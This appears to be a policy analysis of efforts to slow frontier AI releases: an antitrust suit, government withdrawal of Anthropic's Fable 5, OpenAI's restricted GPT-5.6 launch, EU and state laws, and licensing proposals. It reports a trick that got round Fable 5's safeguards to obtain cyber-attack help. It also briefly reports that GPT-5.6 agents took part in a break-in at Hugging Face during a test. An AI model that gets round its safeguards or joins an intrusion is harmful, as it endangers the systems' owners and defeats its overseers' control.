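On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, so a company that decides by itself to withhold a model does not violate it. The plaintiffs want an injunction and three times their losses. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they argue that a slowdown could harm people who pay for the products (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

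The plaintiffs, who have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei wrote in his essay that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Publicly supporting the same policy is not necessarily an agreement, so Lehane's confirmation looks like stronger evidence of one than the essays, though that depends on what the companies discussed.

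The risk of such suits was foreseeable. Felstead (2025) had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action could deter companies from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources, even when doing so clearly benefits the public.

Even so, the companies have found little support for an exemption. They asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one, and the administration's reply implied that they wanted protection from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse and propose a different way to structure safety talks (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026). The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller believes existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust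 Debate*).

Miller may well be right about sharing test results, and that alone would help a developer learn of a danger that its rivals had found and it had missed. A promise not to release a product before a certain date is much closer to what a cartel does, but it is the kind of promise that two developers in a prisoner's dilemma need.

### Investors and staff

Axios estimates that a record one-third of American wealth is in shares tied to AI, and investors are usually thought to favour speed. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for very large share sales when they called for a slowdown. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic did go public, and *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, to $98.85, on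 the news of its 14-day waiting period and training delay. Investors evidently didn't regard a delay of weeks as a serious loss, but one morning's trading doesn't show how they would react to a delay of a year.

Developers that proposed a slowdown may also have seen an advantage in it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry shouldn't be left to regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A general slowdown lets the leader keep its lead, and a company that already has the best product gives up less by slowing down.

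Developers also face pressure from their own staff to hold back. Axios lists several senior safety and ethics staff who had recently left OpenAI, and quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, as saying that even more researchers would have left without the August pause. Amodei describes using the same pressure on rivals by asking recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies often then take an interest in the practice.

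A benefit of this kind has the same effect in the payoff tables as an expected loss from releasing. If withholding helped a developer keep its best researchers, and that were worth $3 billion a year, the first table would become an assurance game even without any risk of disaster. But employees can reward restraint only if they know about it, and those paid in shares also gain when the company sells more.

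### What an agreement to withhold would need

The parties would first have to agree on which models to withhold. OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds differently, and both leave a lot to judgment, so one company could call a model too dangerous while another released an equivalent model in good faith. Common tests would help them agree about hacking ability, but it would be much harder to agree on how deceptive a model may be.

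They would also have to verify that everyone was keeping the agreement. Amodei's evaluators would work inside the companies, as some bank supervisors do inside banks, with offices, access badges and company laptops. They could see whether a company was training or using a model it had promised to hold back. However, Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show how little the public may learn even when evaluators have access. And even if evaluators confirm that a company ran its tests, they may not be able to tell whether the model is safe.

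Suppose A and B agree to withhold, and face the first payoff table again with every new generation of models. Each withholds until the other releases, then releases every time from then on. A developer that cheats gets 12 once and 8 in every later round, instead of 10 in every round. Cheating brings no gain on average if, after each round, there is at least a 50 per cent chance of another. Fast detection matters because the required chance rises to 71 per cent if the other developer takes two rounds to notice, and to 84 per cent if it takes four.

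This threat punishes one dangerous release with another, which also harms the public, so a fine or the loss of access to computing power would be a better punishment. The threat would also fail against a developer whose AI sped up its research so much that nobody could catch up, because that developer would have no reason to fear later rounds. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That is far from an unbeatable lead, but it explains why developers worry more about the next few rounds than about later ones.

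Chinese developers are the hardest to include in an agreement. Their best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by months, so an agreement among American companies alone would probably not keep an ability out of circulation for much longer than that. China also has little reason to trust an American proposal. The day before employees published "Pacing the Frontier", its commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism". Amodei wants to negotiate with China but also to keep restricting its access to advanced chips. He still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

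The main argument that an agreement is feasible is that it would need few parties. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and they need large numbers of scarce chips in data centres that are hard to hide. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the July statement, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. The two countries have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei has not shown how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination. If a small lead wouldn't have that effect, both countries could risk slowing down a little without being sure that the other had done so.

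Sceptics can reply that better algorithms may let developers build dangerous models with fewer chips, and that a government could train one in secret. The parties would also have to trust each other for years, while a generation of models can be replaced in months. These objections are strong against an agreement to stop altogether, but weaker against one to test models before release, because a country that cheated would gain only the weeks or months that testing takes.

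Amodei ranks possible agreements with China in a similar way. The most feasible would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models for severe risks before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The ban on dangerous uses would not require any developer to withhold a model, so even if governments agreed on it soon, a company with a dangerous model would face the same pressure to release it before rivals released theirs.

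## Government power to block or delay a release

A voluntary agreement to withhold dangerous models fails if one capable developer doesn't join. A government can forbid every developer in its jurisdiction from releasing such a model, so none of them loses customers to a rival by complying. It can also overrule a developer that wants to release one.

In the earlier example of five developers that are each 90 per cent likely to withhold a dangerous model, the chance that at least one releases it is 41 per cent. If a regulator checks every planned release and stops 80 per cent of the dangerous ones, each developer's chance of releasing a dangerous model falls from 10 to 2 per cent, and the chance that at least one does so falls to about 10 per cent. This assumes that the regulator makes different mistakes from the developers. If it relies on their tests, it will tend to miss the dangers they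 missed.

The US government first used a power to block or delay the release of an AI model in June 2026, when it intervened in releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Congress had passed no law for this purpose.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. The order concerns what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyber defence. Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop secret tests of this ability, and assigned the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

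The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Many news reports, including *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026), instead described the 30 days as coming before public release. If the trusted partners then had the model to themselves for three weeks, the public could wait more than seven weeks after the government first got access.

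The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to an analysis in Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing this way, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers refuse to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order also focuses on hacking, so a model could be dangerous in biology without being covered.

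### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

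The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was. Rozenshtein recounts the government's version, as told by the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get round the model's safeguards and obtain something that worked as a cyber weapon. The government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and resorted to export controls when Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow trick that had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. The company argued that if every developer had to recall a model over such a finding, new releases would essentially stop.

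Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the marginal risk from this particular trick was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so Amazon and the government could repeat the comparison.

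The legal basis was also disputed. Under American export rules, the Commerce Department can, without public notice or comment, send a company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for a particular export from then on. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Handing over a model's weights would fit this rule fairly well, but Anthropic's customers receive only answers to the questions they send, not the weights.

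Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that access to the model is an export. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by distillation, so access to the model amounts to access to the technology. But the rule about foreigners inside the country does not cover compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. The department also cited a regulation on military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country.

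Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible, but notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access. There would have been little need for the bill if existing law clearly covered such access, so the government's case looks weak as applied to ordinary users, though stronger for employees who handle the weights. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Anthropic objected but complied, as most companies would rather than defy a national security order and hope to win later.

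The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work with official testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

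### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had made such a request before a model came out.

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and knew that it might have to release the model in stages. It had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model to about 20 approved companies. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that this kind of approval process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed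 them, including those defending computers against attack. OpenAI agreed this time because it thought cooperation was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical level in cybersecurity under OpenAI's own rules. In tests on two browsers, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI would therefore have released the model to everyone, but changed that decision because of the government's request. No developer's framework gives outsiders the power to change a release decision.

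The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had then given OpenAI "the green light". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. A White House official denied that the administration had approved the release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that developers decide when and how widely to release their models. On the official account, OpenAI had agreed to a request, so the delay neither had nor needed a legal basis.

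Twelve days after the public launch, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face. A longer review of the release would not have prevented the break-in, because the agents were running in one of OpenAI's own tests.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026). Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sets out the argument more fully in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a licence, but the government now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets the model early and influences when everyone else does. Conner argues that after what happened to Anthropic, every developer has to treat a "voluntary" request as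 backed by a threat.

The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) has very different politics but agrees. It calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than an open one, because a company has almost no way to dispute a decision that officially does not exist. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also undermined the White House's denial when Fable 5 returned by writing that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

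Conner's description fits the events of June and July well, but it is harder to judge whether it fits later releases because the framework is secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finished the framework in August but not published it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. In early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration still declined to hand over key documents. Licence applicants normally know the rules, and the public can check whether officials follow them, but here only the officials and the companies they have consulted can do so.

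### What European and state laws allow

The European Union has a law that can stop a release, while California and New York mainly require disclosure.

| Law | When it applies | Which developers it covers | Whether it can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Any that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, with stricter duties for models that pose systemic risk | Yes, within the EU, but developers need no approval in advance |
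| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Large developers, by similar thresholds | No |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate other models as posing such a risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can demand changes or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

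The maximum fine for breaking these rules is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $30 billion, that is $900 million. A fine of that size would not change the decision of either developer in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, where each gained at least $2 billion by releasing. For Google's parent company, which had sales of $350 billion in 2024, the maximum would be over $10 billion, which would be enough to change the decision. The figures for the two rivals were invented, but they show why an order to withdraw a model may matter more than the fine.

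Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the EU's paperwork, but not if their model poses systemic risk. Foreign developers have the same duties as European ones if they offer a model in the EU, but those duties are harder to enforce when a company has no office or customers there and people just download its model. A developer can avoid the law by keeping a model out of the EU. The law does not apply to military uses, and it largely leaves out models that a company develops and tests but never puts on the market.

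California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer that discloses a grave risk and releases the model anyway may not have violated SB 53, unless its own framework forbade the release. Even then, the possible fine of $1 million is trivial for a company of this size.

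New York came closer to a ban in June 2025, when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited releasing a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The final version dropped the ban and resembles California's law. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. Congress could override both state laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

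Neither state exempts open-weight or foreign developers as such, but thresholds based on computing power can miss them. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model as six times its active parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trained on. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. As training methods improve, more models will have dangerous abilities without reaching the thresholds. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two thirds every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years.

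### Amodei's proposal

Days before the Commerce Department's letter, Amodei had called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had until then supported disclosure laws, including those in California and New York and a similar one in Illinois. The new proposal takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as its model, since aircraft are useful and can kill many people if badly built. It has five elements:

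1. Qualified outsiders must test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.
2. The government can block or deter the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks in those four areas, in light of the outside assessment. The law must protect companies against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
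3. The testers can work for a government agency, or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
4. Developers must protect their weights against theft, regularly hire people to attack their systems, and work with the government against the most capable thieves.
5. Developers must promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

The last two elements would extend duties that already exist in Europe and partly in California. Compulsory outside testing would be a much larger change. If developers could choose and pay private testers themselves, the most lenient tester would get the most business. Credit-rating agencies competed for banks' business in a similar way before the 2008 financial crisis. A government could avoid this by assigning the testers and setting their fees.

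A law allowing the government to block releases would bind every developer it covers, which no company framework can do. Amodei leaves open how much risk is unacceptable, and that is the hardest part of the law to write. If testers found a 2 per cent chance that a model would help someone carry out a major attack, and the law did not define "unacceptable", officials would have to decide whether that was too much. OpenAI and Anthropic have the same difficulty with their own thresholds, but a government would have to defend its decision in court.

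Amodei also wants the government to be able to reverse a release, which is possible for models that run on a developer's own servers. He expects stricter measures may be necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Since then, members of Congress have introduced at least two bills on the subject, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Conner regards both as early attempts.

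### Capture and favouritism

Axios also predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The worry is reasonable because testing has a fixed cost. A $5 million assessment would cost a company with sales of $30 billion less than 0.02 per cent of its revenue, but it would cost a start-up with sales of $50 million 10 per cent. Large companies can also employ former officials and help write the standards.

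A threshold can spare small developers this cost, provided it is based on danger rather than on what suits incumbents. Few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model, and those that can could probably pay for the tests too. But a high threshold would also let a small company release a dangerous model it trained cheaply, so lawmakers can't avoid the conflict entirely. Public money for testing smaller developers' models would help.

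Secrecy makes regulatory capture more likely. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies had read the White House's framework while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A company that knows the tests can prepare for them months ahead. This is an argument for a published law, which Anthropic also wants. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make it wrong about this.

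Regulators can also be captured slowly, as they come to depend on the expertise of the companies they oversee. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA's example therefore supports Amodei's case for inspection less strongly than the general safety of flying suggests. An AI regulator that had to borrow staff from the companies it inspected would run the same risk.

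Another danger is that a government may use this power against companies it dislikes. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court when the Commerce Department imposed the export controls. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush Anthropic. The restriction of GPT-5.6 two weeks later makes pure revenge less likely, since OpenAI also had to give up its planned open launch. But the government only asked OpenAI to limit its release, whereas it ordered Anthropic to cut off users of models already on sale.

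Conner imagines an administration that gives the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats, or delays one company's model while the president's family is invested in a competitor. The James Madison Institute concludes that a government should not have this power over releases, since every future administration would inherit it. It prefers that developers share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which requires no new law.

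The events of June are the best reply to that, because the government took two models off the market without a licensing law. Anthropic therefore had no published standard to point to and no hearing before it lost its customers. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overturn the decision. Those protections would apply whichever power the president used. A determined administration could still act in bad faith, but it would have to give reasons that a judge could examine.

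### What regulators know, and how fast they can act

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, a point he attributes to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Anthropic has had the same trouble with its own rules. He warns that requirements that matter very little can easily take up 95 per cent of the work of following a fixed list, while the list omits some of the largest risks. A law is much harder to change than a company's own list, so he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that failed in 2024.

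The Fable 5 case looks like an example of the problem. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the government withdrew a model over something that models already on sale could do. A regulator could have checked this in hours by running the same requests on three or four other models. There was also no agreed measure of how serious such a trick was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a trick by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

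A law can account for what lawmakers don't yet know by specifying who decides and what evidence they need, and letting an agency set and update the tests. The agency would need people who understand the models. CAISI evidently has some, but OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer its questions, so it was not working independently of the developer.

Legislation is also slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. In that time, developers went from GPT-3 to models that break into hardened systems. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5 came out, but it explained little to the company and nothing to its customers. A law could keep most of that speed by allowing a short emergency suspension that ends automatically unless the government presents its evidence to a court.

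Another complaint is that reviews slow American companies and help Chinese ones. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by a risk intelligence company, warned in June that the restrictions could give Chinese rivals a victory in developing and selling competing models. In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model was about 93 days behind the leading closed models, so a review that delayed every release by 30 days would cut their market lead by about a third.

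The delay would not use up a third of the lead in ability, because American developers could keep training while they waited. It would mainly hurt sales and the customers who have to wait, and it would do less harm if officials tested the model at the same time as the developer. The complaint is weaker than it sounds for a delay of weeks, but if reviews regularly took six months, foreign customers would have good reason to buy elsewhere.

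### Open-weight and foreign models

A government can order a company to switch off a model on its servers, as one did in June, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Governments would therefore have to use any power to block open weights mostly before release, when officials know least about how people will use them.

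American courts might not allow that. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. One difficulty is freedom of speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for protecting model weights is weaker, since nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers, but a court might still regard publishing them as speech. The government would also need a clear mandate from Congress, because judges have become reluctant to let agencies claim major new powers under old laws.

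People who value open models fear that a licensing law would effectively ban them. A regulator that has to assume the worst about every download may never approve one, and researchers would lose models they can take apart. A law limited to the four dangers on Amodei's list would not affect most open models. For models above the threshold, developers could let researchers examine them on secured computers. Researchers could do less this way than with a free download, but that loss seems worth accepting for a model that could really help someone start a pandemic.

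Blocking or delaying a release is much harder to justify if the same ability is available from abroad. An American law would bind Amazon but not Moonshot AI, and anyone who could download Moonshot's Kimi would still have that ability. The US government could forbid American companies to host a foreign model, which would deter casual users and most businesses, but not a criminal with a copy and enough chips. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that the congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. Such a switch could have shut down OpenAI's agents, which ran on computers the company controlled, but it would not stop a copy running in another country.
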